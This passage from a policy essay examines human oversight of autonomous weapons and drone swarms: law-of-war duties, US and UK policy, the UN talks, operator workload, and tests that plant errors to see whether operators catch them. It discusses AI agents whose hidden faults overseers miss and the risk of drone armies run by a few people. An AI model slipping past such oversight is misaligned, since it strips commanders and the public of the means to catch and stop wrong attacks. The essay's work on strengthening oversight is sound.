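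According to CSIS, Russia has come closest to a drone that can do everything from navigation to attack by itself, and is learning from its use in Ukraine. CSIS argues that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating, and should begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises, where it controls the conditions.

#### The case against it

Some judgements depend on what happens after the weapon takes off. A soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, which makes attacking that soldier unlawful. A tank may stop beside a school bus. The tank is still a lawful type of target in the right area at the right time, but the expected harm to civilians from hitting it is now much greater.

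The comparison with missiles also weakens as flights get longer. A car driving at 60 kilometres an hour could arrive from 3 kilometres away during a three-minute missile flight, but from 120 kilometres away during a two-hour drone search, so planners of the search have to foresee the movements of far more people. Advance permission is easier to defend for a short attack on warships in open sea than for a long search of a town, even with the same drone and software.

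Minefields are a poor precedent for supporters to cite. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because mines go on killing civilians long after the reason for laying them has gone. Laying a mine in effect gives permission to attack with no end date, and the mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Time limits and better sensors would reduce both problems, but a drone that recognises tanks well may still be unable to recognise a surrender.

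### What the law of war requires

Three duties in the law of war apply to every attack, whichever way a person authorises it:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must direct force only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
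- **Precaution.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Software can help most with distinction, at least for objects such as warships that are hard to mistake for anything else. Proportionality is harder to automate because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which are unlike things, and because the advantage can change. For example, the military advantage of destroying a bridge may disappear when the enemy retreats. The duty to cancel an attack is most at risk when one operator covers many weapons, because it applies when a problem becomes apparent, and an operator watching another drone may never see the problem.

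None of these duties limits the number of weapons per person or sets a minimum time per decision, and the word "feasible" leaves room for argument about both. The duty of precaution also binds the people who plan attacks. A force might claim that a 15-second check was all that was feasible for an operator with so many targets, but its planners chose to give one operator 12 drones. If they could have assigned three operators or launched four drones, a longer check was feasible.

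Advance permission also raises the question of what counts as one attack. If 12 drones destroy 12 vehicles under a single permission, a commander might treat the strikes as one attack and weigh all the expected harm before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, each needs its own assessment, but nobody makes one at the time of the strike. The broader the permission and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to describe everything done under it as one attack.

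### The American directive and its planned update

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 version also changed "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, to "will" in this requirement. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was not intended to alter the meaning.

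Some of the directive's rules relate to operators' attention. Controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and give clear feedback on what the weapon is doing, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. The directive sets no limit on the number of weapons per operator.

Its review process could also miss a rise in that number. A previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. That list does not include the number of weapons each person covers. A weapon that only proposes and ranks targets for an operator to select counts as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from senior review. The operator with 30 seconds per target could therefore be using a system that no senior official had to review under this process, because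 a person formally selects every target.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets and directs drones, if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Software that runs a whole group of drones would then fall under the same rules as the drones. This change alone would not cover software if a person approves each of its proposals, even hurriedly.

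The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest published version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can control. It defines control as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. Officials could use the annual reviews to examine how many weapons one person can control in this sense.

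Congress may put part of the policy into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, text in the 2026 defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not describe what that judgement involves. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. If the incident reports record how many weapons each operator was covering, they could eventually show whether mistakes become more common as that number rises.

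### The Red Cross, the UK and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians. It also recommends that people supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

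Of the terms used in these positions, "scale" comes closest to the number of weapons per person, but an attack by fifty drones has the same scale whether it has 25 operators or one. The requirement for effective supervision could rule out a single operator, though the Red Cross does not give a ratio.

The UK has argued at the United Nations talks that existing law, properly applied, is enough without a new treaty. In 2023 it joined the United States and several other countries in proposing draft articles based on that law. The articles would prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully, including those whose effects people cannot anticipate and control as the law requires. They set no limit on the number of weapons per operator, which is consistent with the UK's domestic policy of leaving the amount of human control to each project.

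Allies that agree on the law may still describe human control differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, all based on the same legal foundation. If an operator from one country approves targets found by another country's drones, the two forces would need to agree beforehand on what an approval involves.

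The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference. According to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), a preview for the news site JusticeInfo, the meeting was about what could form the basis of a future agreement on autonomous weapons. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

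The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the conference instead told its expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding.

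The experts' 2023 report already listed scale, along with target type, duration and area, among the things that states should restrict when necessary. A rule on the number of weapons per person could be added to that list without setting a single worldwide ratio. For example, states could be required to set a maximum for each weapon and type of mission, and to lower it when the operator must approve every strike or when civilians are likely to be present.

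## How does command change when most subordinates are machines?

A limit on weapons per person would have to work within a chain of command that armed forces designed around people. British commanders rely on subordinates who know the reason for an order and speak up when it no longer makes sense. Software can do much of those subordinates' work, but it is a poor substitute for them as a check on orders. As machines replace people, fewer people can catch a commander's mistake.

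### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander states what to achieve and why, and subordinates choose how. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* lists mission command among the central tenets of British doctrine. The Centre for Army Leadership (2024), a British Army body, describes a decentralised system in which leaders grant freedom of action "with a reason why and within a clear intent". The idea is German in origin. Australia borrowed it in the 1990s through American and British advocates, according to The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business*, an article on an Australian defence website.

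Suppose a company commander tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that ambulances can cross at noon. The lieutenant finds the bridge destroyed but discovers a shallow ford upstream. The lieutenant knows the ambulances need to cross, so he or she secures the ford and radios the new route. The lieutenant might have stayed at the destroyed bridge if the commander hadn't explained the purpose of the order.

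Mission command is partly a response to limited attention. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial summary of US Army doctrine, explains that no one knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or can keep up with the number of them. Commanders can turn their attention elsewhere because they trust subordinates to understand the intent and to report when they cannot achieve it. They also count on subordinates to question an order that seems mistaken or unlawful.

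### Adjusting automation instead of trusting people

In paragraph 4.9 of its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence proposes an equivalent of mission command for machines. Commanders would raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances changed, weighing the machines' speed, numbers and precision against the risk. The ministry writes that this "will be how mission command is applied in an AI age", and that humans will remain responsible for assessing risk.

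The comparison has some merit, since mission command never gave everyone the same freedom. The Forge quotes a formula that says subordinates' freedom should depend on their professional knowledge, their dependability and the situation. By that standard, a drone that has surveyed hundreds of empty fields without a fault could be given the freedom to survey the next one, but not to continue into a town.

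But confusion gives commanders a reason to delegate more to people and less to machines. Mission command is most useful when plans fail, because the people on the spot can act without waiting for orders. Under the ministry's proposal, commanders would take control back from machines when events became ambiguous, which is when they have the least attention to spare.

Mission command also assumes that whoever is closest to events understands them best. In a drone force, the machine is closest, and the person who can interpret the scene may be many kilometres away, seeing only what the machine transmits.

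| What a good human subordinate does | What software can supply |
|---|---|
| Carries out the task and chooses the method | Much of this, in conditions its designers planned for |
| Works out what the commander would want when the plan fails | New plans for a stated goal, but little help with a purpose nobody stated |
| Reports problems | Prompt reports of anything sensors can measure, but not of mistakes the software cannot detect |
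| Questions an order | A refusal if the order breaks a written rule, or a request to clarify it |
| Takes over if the leader dies | A new division of tasks among the machines, but no authority to choose a new mission |
| Answers for the result | A record of events, but nobody to hold responsible |

Language models may narrow some of these gaps. A model that can take goals in plain language might also flag orders that conflict with their stated purpose. A commander would still need to know how often the model missed such conflicts.

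Human subordinates have failings too. The ministry observes that an automated system lacks initiative when the enemy does something unexpected, but that shock will not paralyse it. People may also keep quiet in front of a superior. In a 2024 UK Government note on decision-making, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle warn of "authority bias" in rigid military hierarchies. Software that queries any order to attack near a hospital would query a general's order as readily as a corporal's, but a general who can change the settings could remove the check instead of having to justify the order.

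Walker and Smeddle's note was one of five that the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre released to introduce a joint concept note due in late 2024 (*Command and control in the future*, 2024). The publication that followed, the ministry's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), came out in September 2025. It holds that mission command remains valid at the tactical level, because people close to an operation are likely to make faster and better decisions, but it does not explain how this applies when the closest subordinate is a machine.

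### The Army's limit of five

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence cited Army doctrine that a span of command should not exceed five subordinate groupings. It set this beside research on memory, which found that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two, but only two or three when the items keep changing. The ministry did not show how these figures lead to five. In May 2022 the Army withdrew the edition of the ministry's *Land Operations* that was current in 2018, and the Centre for Army Leadership now cites a newer one, so five may no longer be the rule.

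Machines need no leadership, but they still add to a commander's mental load. Whether the limit of five groupings applies to machines depends on what counts as a grouping.

A commander can direct more subordinates when they are organized into groups with their own leaders. A platoon commander with three sections of eight soldiers deals mainly with three corporals, who deal with everyone else. Similarly, one person could command five groups of 20 drones if software led each group. The commander would have a span of control of five and a machine-to-operator ratio of 100 to one.

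This works only while each group behaves as a unit. When a section gets into trouble, its corporal handles the lost or wounded soldiers and gives the platoon commander one report. If jamming scatters a group of 20 drones and the software cannot regroup them, the commander has to deal with four groups and 20 separate drones, or 24 items instead of five. The limit of five carries over only if the software can manage a group's failures as well as its routine work.

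### A platoon and a hundred drones

In a hypothetical example, two forces have orders to search the same village and attack an enemy position inside it. One is a platoon of 30 people: a lieutenant, a sergeant, three eight-person sections each led by a corporal, and four others. The other has a commander, four operators and 100 drones, 25 per operator. A family is sheltering beside the enemy position, and neither commander knows they are there.

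**Who sees the family?** The drones cover far more of the village, with 100 cameras that can look over walls and record everything. But if each operator studies one picture at a time, the four of them see only four of the 100 views. An operator who gives each drone ten seconds takes over four minutes to check all 25. The platoon has 30 soldiers, though many will be watching the same street or taking cover. A drone is more likely to film the family, but a soldier who sees them is more likely to realise at once what their presence means for the attack.

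Fewer people can object to an order when most subordinates are machines. In the platoon, an order to fire goes from the lieutenant to a corporal and then to a soldier, either of whom could stop it. In the drone force, it goes from the commander to one operator. If each of these subordinates independently had a 50% chance of noticing the family and speaking up, the platoon would catch the mistake 75% of the time and the drone force 50%. The platoon's real advantage could be smaller, because the corporal and the soldier may share the same false belief, or larger, because other soldiers nearby might shout a warning. If operators are allowed to approve attacks by themselves, nobody else in the drone force has to agree.

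**Who answers for the error?** Investigators could ask the soldier, the corporal and the lieutenant what they saw and why they acted. The drone operator could explain the approval, but perhaps not why the software reported no civilians. Whoever trained the software, updated the map or assigned 25 drones to each operator might have caused the error.

The British Army states in its approach to robotics that commanders will remain "wholly accountable" for what machines do, and that military systems will always keep a "safety catch". Walker and Smeddle find it unclear who takes responsibility for an AI model's errors, and ask how far back in the model's development the blame should go after a catastrophe. The Army's rule makes the commander accountable for such errors, but the commander may have been unable to prevent them.

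The two forces also cope differently with losses. If the lieutenant dies, the sergeant, who already knows the purpose of the mission, takes over. If one drone operator dies, the other three must each supervise about 33 drones. But the drone force can lose 25 machines without losing a person, which is a major reason for using them.

### More firepower for junior people

Ten Ukrainian drone operators wiped out two simulated battalions in one day of NATO's Hedgehog exercise, according to DroneXL. The site doesn't describe the rules or conditions, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a real battle. But it illustrates how a team hardly bigger than a section could have the firepower of a much larger unit. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, and a lieutenant colonel and a staff plan its attacks. A sergeant in charge of ten operators would have no staff and less experience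 than a lieutenant colonel.

The ministry's 2025 note would extend junior commanders' reach further by letting tactical commanders direct capabilities from other domains, such as air or cyber, within their area. This fits mission command, but one junior commander's error could then do more harm. A force could base authority on an action's possible harm as well as on rank. For example, a sergeant might be free to order any number of surveillance flights but need a second person's agreement to order more than three attacks in an hour.

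Operators' jobs would change too. The Army expects soldiers to go from controlling machines to giving them tasks, and then to supervising them, with less burden on the user at each stage. Steering should take less work, but supervisors' attention can wander and their skills can fade, as described earlier.

The Army expects that by 2035 it will have junior commanders who have never operated or fought without robotic and autonomous systems. They may quickly notice when a drone behaves oddly, but have little experience to draw on when jamming grounds the fleet. They may also have less practice at leading people. In the imagined platoon, three corporals are learning to lead a section, while none of the four drone operators leads anyone. An army that replaced most of its platoons like this would need another way to teach future commanders when to trust a subordinate and when to listen to an objection.

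### Shared machines

In 2018 the ministry proposed a shared pool of drones, arguing that a drone only one operator can control is useful only when that operator is in a position to act on the target. In 2025 it also called for a "digital targeting web" that could link any sensor to any shooter. The drone that finds a target, the person who decides to attack it and the weapon that hits it could then belong to three different units.

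In the same note, the UK Ministry of Defence insists that all commanders must understand at all times who has authority and who is accountable. It gives legal and ethical reasons, and also a practical one: doubt causes delay. Frequent handovers make this clarity hard to maintain. If 100 drones each change hands every two hours, there are 50 handovers an hour. If one handover in 100 goes wrong, a drone ends up without a clear controller about once every two hours.

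The ministry's proposed asset owner would know who had borrowed each drone, but not whether the borrower was watching it. Pilots who share a cockpit handle a similar problem by saying aloud who has control. A drone force could hold the lender responsible until the borrower accepts the drone, and prevent any armed drone from firing without a confirmed controller.

A unit that borrows a drone also needs to know what the drone was doing and why. Suppose the unit borrows a drone that is circling a road junction and sends it to look at a farm. The lender's patrol, which was relying on the drone to warn of vehicles, is now exposed. Mission command would normally prevent this because both units would know the patrol's purpose. Units that share a pool of drones therefore have to pass on the intent along with the controls.

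### Commanders who intervene directly

Better communications have tempted senior commanders to watch low-level fighting and interfere as it happens, but they cannot usefully micromanage an exchange that lasts two seconds. In paragraph 3.12 of the 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence forecasts that better machines and human-machine teaming will probably reverse the trend towards interference, because fast tactical fighting will favour the side that makes the best use of people and machines in its decisions.

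The ministry also expects machines to send brief reports instead of continuous streams of data, which would give senior officers less to watch. But surveillance and searches of towns are often slow enough for a general to follow. Drones also make it easier to interfere. To move a section of soldiers, a general has to go through a corporal, who may explain why they should stay. A general with access to the controls could move three drones with a few clicks and leave a gap in the search that the operator might not notice.

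The ministry offered no measurements to support its forecast, and its later work gives some reason to doubt it. In 2025 it was still urging the armed forces to stop feeding everything to one commander, because this creates a single point of failure and risks "cognitive overload". It said existing command structures generally default to a hierarchy with control at the operational level, which runs whole campaigns. Preset permissions could limit interference by letting senior officers see a drone's pictures but not steer it, though those officers would have to agree to the restrictions.

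### A large force under a few people

As each person commands more machines, a small group could direct a force that once needed the cooperation of thousands. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's help. He also worries that leaders in democracies might get around the safeguards that stop an army from turning on its own citizens.

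The protection that human refusal provides could shrink quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader orders 10,000 drones to attack peaceful protesters, and each operator has a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm.

| Drones per operator | Operators | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18% |

The true chance could be lower still, because a leader who needs only ten operators can pick the most loyal.

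Amodei has in mind millions or billions of drones controlled by AI far more powerful than today's, and notes that most weapons now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. DroneXL argues that AI removes most of the friction that logistics, legal approval and hierarchy create, but present drone forces still need people to build, move, arm and repair the machines. These people can refuse to take part in an attack only if they know about it, and a technician who changes batteries may never learn the target. The important number is how many people know the purpose of an attack and can stop it.

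Amodei regards drones as key to Ukraine's defence and supports giving democracies AI, which Anthropic helps to supply, for their own defence. The essay recommends great caution with fully autonomous weapons rather than a ban, and more direct oversight of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. A legislature could not approve every strike, but it could require commanders to get consent from someone outside the chain of command before using more than a set number of armed drones. Waiting for consent would be impractical against incoming missiles, but reasonable for an attack that took days to plan.

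### What digital records could add

Digital records could make it easier to hold commanders to account. After a firefight, investigators often have to reconcile the memories of frightened people. A drone force could record each camera's footage, how the software labelled it, who approved the attack and how long that person looked at the picture. A full log of orders and screen displays might have settled the conflicting accounts of the Patriot shootings of 2003.

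The UK Ministry of Defence wants AI tools to track decisions and the reasoning behind them. Much planning is spoken, so this would require reliable speech-to-text software. The tools could then point out inconsistent reasoning or a relevant law in time to change the plan. The ministry also wants military messaging to include "non-repudiation", proof of who sent a message, so that the sender cannot later deny sending it.

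Such records have gaps. A log can record that an operator pressed "approve" after six seconds, but not what the operator understood. Walker and Smeddle point out that an AI system's decisions are often opaque and hard to trace to an individual, so even a complete log of its outputs may not explain them. A one-way attack drone destroys any data it has not transmitted when it explodes, and jamming may block the last and most important pictures. Because 100 drones on a two-hour mission could record 200 hours of video, investigators will probably search it only if someone has already reported harm.

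Records also tend to make the operator who pressed the button look at fault. To judge the operator fairly, investigators would need to know how many drones the operator was overseeing, how many alerts were waiting and who had set that workload. They would also need records the chain of command could not alter. A leader who controlled both the drones and their logs could erase the evidence, so a court or a parliamentary committee might have to hold a copy.

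## How could human oversight be tested, and why might it go untested?

An exercise can succeed without testing oversight, because if the machines make no serious error, the operator has nothing to catch. An inattentive operator would then get the same result as an alert one. Good systems rarely make serious errors, so most short exercises will not show whether operators would catch them. To find out, a force has to plant errors, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of guns and bombs into X-ray scans. British and NATO researchers have called for tests of human control, but the methods are still in development, and the United States has cut the staff of its main test office.

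### The arithmetic of a clean exercise

Suppose that a group of armed drones makes one serious error per 1,000 engagements, such as selecting a bus as a target, and that the errors are independent of one another. Then:

chance of no error = (1 − error rate)^(number of engagements)

If a system has a 0.1% chance of error in each engagement, the chance of no errors in an exercise with 200 engagements is 0.999^200, or about 82%. There is a 16% chance of exactly one error and only a 2% chance of more. Catching a single error proves little, because an operator who misses half of all errors would catch it half the time.

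If a commander judged the exercise by whether any drone attacked the wrong target, a pass would hardly distinguish good oversight from none. An operator who catches no errors would pass 82% of the time, compared with 90% for one who catches half of them and 98% for one who catches nine in ten.

The number of errors an operator must catch, without missing any, to show that the true miss rate is below a chosen limit is:

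errors needed = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − miss rate), rounded up

To show with 95% confidence that an operator misses less than 5% of errors, a test needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4 errors, rounded up to 59, and the operator must catch them all. An operator who missed 5% of errors would do that less than 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%, the operator must catch 299 out of 299. If the operator misses one error, the test for the 5% limit needs 93 errors instead of 59.

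If errors occur once per 1,000 engagements, it would take about 59,000 engagements, or 295 exercises of this size, to produce 59 errors. No force will run that many to test one arrangement. The formula also assumes that the test errors resemble those the operator will meet in service. Catching 59 drones that strayed off their routes shows nothing about whether the operator would notice a misidentified bus. If 20 operators share the 59 errors, the result describes the group's average and could hide one very poor operator.

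### Differences between trials and service

Even an exercise with plenty of errors can mislead if it makes the operator's job easier than it will be in service. Aircraft, batteries and safe airspace are limited, so a force may test an operator with four drones and later assign twelve. The force cannot simply scale up the result, because delays can grow much faster than the number of drones. In the queue described earlier, going from 16 drones to 19 multiplied the average wait by almost five.

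The people in a trial also differ from those who will do the job later. Both swarm commanders at Fort Campbell had spent years developing the system. People in trials are usually fresh, well trained and expecting trouble, because they know evaluators are watching. An operator who has seen no serious error for three months is likely to watch less closely, and people miss a larger share of rare events than of common ones.

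Evaluators may also choose measures that don't show whether human oversight works. Drake's RUSI commentary proposes that buyers of one-to-many systems prioritize operator workload, how quickly a group of drones can take on a new task, and how quickly new drones can join it. These measures are useful, but an operator who approves everything without looking would have a low workload and could redirect the group quickly.

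An operator's confidence is also a poor measure of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained faults with no visible sign. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. Speed can mislead too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Both studies involved office-style software, not weapons, but a military trial that recorded only speed and confidence could similarly overestimate how well operators catch errors.

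Approval rates are hard to interpret. If one proposed attack in 1,000 is wrong, the approval rate is 99.9% for a perfect operator and 100% for a careless one who approves everything. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording which proposals operators reject and why.

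#### Results that go out of date

Drake quotes a 2024 estimate by Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of RUSI that drones need updates to their software, sensors and radios "every six to 12 weeks" to stay effective. If a trial takes three months to plan, run and analyse, its results may describe a version no unit still uses. Even an update that makes the software more accurate overall can change which mistakes it makes. Operators who had learned to double-check vehicles under trees might then need to double-check those in shadow.

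Some systems change without an update. Richard and colleagues describe an AI agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the officer taking over cannot tell the two apart. The agent's stored memory affects what it does, but changes to that memory don't change the version number, so nothing prompts a new test.

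Faster buying leaves less time for testing before a system enters service. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the UK has had a three-month fast lane for software and AI since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service, so even one good trial before purchase would not be enough.

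### How airports test their screeners

Airports have the same problem, because a baggage screener may go a whole career without seeing a real bomb. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Airports typically add threat images to 1% to 4% of b
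ag images.

The UK regulates a threat image projection scheme for cabin baggage. QinetiQ has supported the scheme for over 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The company also helped to run the 2016 British trial of operators with four or five uncrewed systems.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of records from a European airport. The system had inserted almost 1.2 million threat images, in 2.9% of bags, for 728 screeners. The researchers wanted to know whether scores on these images could be used to distinguish good screeners from poor ones and to predict how well people found physical objects.

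They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups, as long as the images were hard enough. Decisions about an individual, such as ordering more training, call for at least 0.8. A standard formula gives the effect of a longer test:

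new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the original reliability and *k* is the new test's length divided by the original's. Doubling the test from 100 images to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. The airport's data followed this formula closely.

The researchers compared these scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, equivalent to a rise from a 79% chance to about 85%.

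The method has weaknesses that a military version would share. Screeners found more of the planted images than of the physical items, so their scores overstated how well they detected physical items. An earlier study of an international airport found that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. Average scores rose to about 90% over the four years, but screeners could have become more skilled or just more familiar with the same pictures. Once most screeners scored near the top, the test became worse at telling them apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The airport also had no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners with higher scores were more skilled or just more willing to press the button.

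The 79% figure came from certified professionals who usually screened images for about 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that EU rules set 20 minutes as the limit to keep performance from declining. Someone who finds 79% of errors has about a one-in-a-million chance of catching 59 in a row. A force that required its drone operators to miss fewer than 5% of errors might find that nobody could meet that standard at any ratio of drones to operators. It would then need a second check on each attack, or tighter limits on what the drones may attack.

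### A test for drone operators

A test of oversight should begin with a written standard, such as stopping 95% of wrong attacks before they cause harm, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the results. Boardman and McNeish have drafted requirements that leave such figures blank for each project to fill in, and they expect many of the acceptance tests to have users work with a live or simulated system.

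#### Choosing and planting the errors

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them and whether the available interventions work. Errors planted to test an overseer should therefore vary. Some could trigger an alert, as when a drone leaves its route. Others should trigger no alert. For example, the software could label a bus an armoured vehicle with high confidence, a map could omit a clinic, or civilians could arrive after the operator has approved a strike. Some errors should affect every drone at once, because drones running the same software can make the same mistake.

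*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which proposes tests of people in partly automated cars, warns that badly designed automation can spoil an assessment of the driver. The test may then measure how well people cope with a poor design. Evaluators of a drone system could distinguish design faults from operator faults by first asking an expert to find each planted error using the operator's display, with no time limit. If the expert cannot find the error, the display is at fault, and training operators will not help.

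Planting errors at a high rate shortens a test but overstates how well operators perform, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. The operator described earlier covers 12 drones and makes 120 decisions an hour. Testing that operator on 59 errors would take about 17 hours at the airport's rate of 2.9%, but about 490 hours at a realistic rate of one in 1,000. Evaluators could use the high rate to compare ratios and displays, then confirm their choice at the realistic rate by having 50 operators work about ten hours each. Some of the errors should come late in long, quiet shifts.

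Evaluators would then raise the ratio in steps, for example from 4 drones to 8, 12 and 16, and stop when operators no longer met the standard. Each step needs at least 59 errors of its own, so four steps need at least 236. Operators should face different errors at each step, and different operators should take the steps in different orders, because otherwise practice or fatigue could look like an effect of the ratio.

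The test should also cut the radio links to some drones without warning, including while the operator is trying to stop one. This would show whether the operator knows which drones can still receive an order. Repeating all four steps with cut links would bring the total to 472 errors.

#### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors the operator identified, divided by all planted errors | Mistaking a quiet exercise for good oversight |
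| False-alarm rate | Correct actions the operator stopped, divided by all correct actions | Rewarding an operator who stops everything |
| Time to intervene | Time from the start of the error to the operator's order, including the slowest cases | Relying on an average that hides dangerous delays |
| Effective interventions | Errors the operator stopped before harm occurred, divided by all planted errors | Counting an order that arrived too late or never reached the drone |

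The rate of effective interventions is the most important measure, because a failure at any stage lowers it. Suppose an operator notices 90% of errors, correctly understands 90% of those, and orders a stop in time for 80% of the errors understood. If 95% of the orders reach the drone, the operator prevents 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 62%, of the wrong attacks. Reporting only the detection rate would overstate this as 90%.

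False alarms matter because correct attacks far outnumber wrong ones. An operator who wrongly stops 2% of correct attacks will stop about 20 correct attacks for every wrong one the drones propose. Commanders will notice the lost targets and may press operators to approve more attacks, so a test should show how many wrong attacks operators would miss under that pressure.

#### Planting errors during service

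A force could also plant errors in everyday operations, as airports do, which would help with the problem of frequent software updates. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 planted images in six months, or about 80 in six weeks. At that rate, 20 drone operators would face 1,600 planted errors during a six-week software version, enough to show whether detection had dropped sharply since the last update.

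Planting errors is riskier in military systems than at an airport. A planted target must never reach a weapon or a shared map, where another unit might act on it. Operators who often see planted errors could also dismiss a real one as a test. Buser and colleagues mention a similar danger at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it planted nothing. A cautious force would plant errors only in surveillance work and in training between missions, and reveal each one as soon as the operator responds.

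### Who is working on this

In Britain, Boardman and McNeish argue that developers should formally assess human control through analysis and testing, across every intended use and in combination with other systems. They concede that the specific methods still need significant work. They also expect that reassessing control quickly during an operation will be necessary but difficult.

The UK Ministry of Defence's new AI Model Arena already puts AI models through realistic missions with varied and hostile inputs, according to CSIS. CSIS wants the arena to have permanent funding and a defined way of feeding its results into checks during service. But the arena evaluates models, and most of the testing duties in JSP 936 also concern the AI. Adding operators to the arena's missions would be a natural next step. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025),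 an article from the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), warns that human oversight may not scale to more capable systems, because people can respond only so quickly. It mainly recommends stress tests and continuous testing of the AI, which could reduce errors but would not show how many of the remaining errors people catch.

NATO has gone further in listing methods. The research group whose ideas Boardman and McNeish drew on published its report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The news site Nordic Defence Sector says the report identifies 17 potential methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to measures of how well people understand the situation. Measures of understanding are valuable, but an operator can answer questions about the drones correctly and still fail to stop one in time.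 A summary of a related symposium by NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control, which suggests that its researchers did not think they had such metrics yet.

Tests with real operators may be years away. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, describes meaningful human control as a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It schedules studies for 2029 and 2030 on how operators override and abort a system's actions, and says only defence agencies have the access to operators that such studies need. Britain's AI taskforce, which works in sprints of six to nine months, could complete several sprints before those studies begin.

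Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents make it harder to rely on human supervision. They did not assess how to test that supervision, because testing it requires experiments on people, which their collection did not cover. They add that judging whether operators trust a system to the right degree requires a stable record of how well it performs. An AI that keeps changing therefore makes its operators harder to test too.

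#### The American test office

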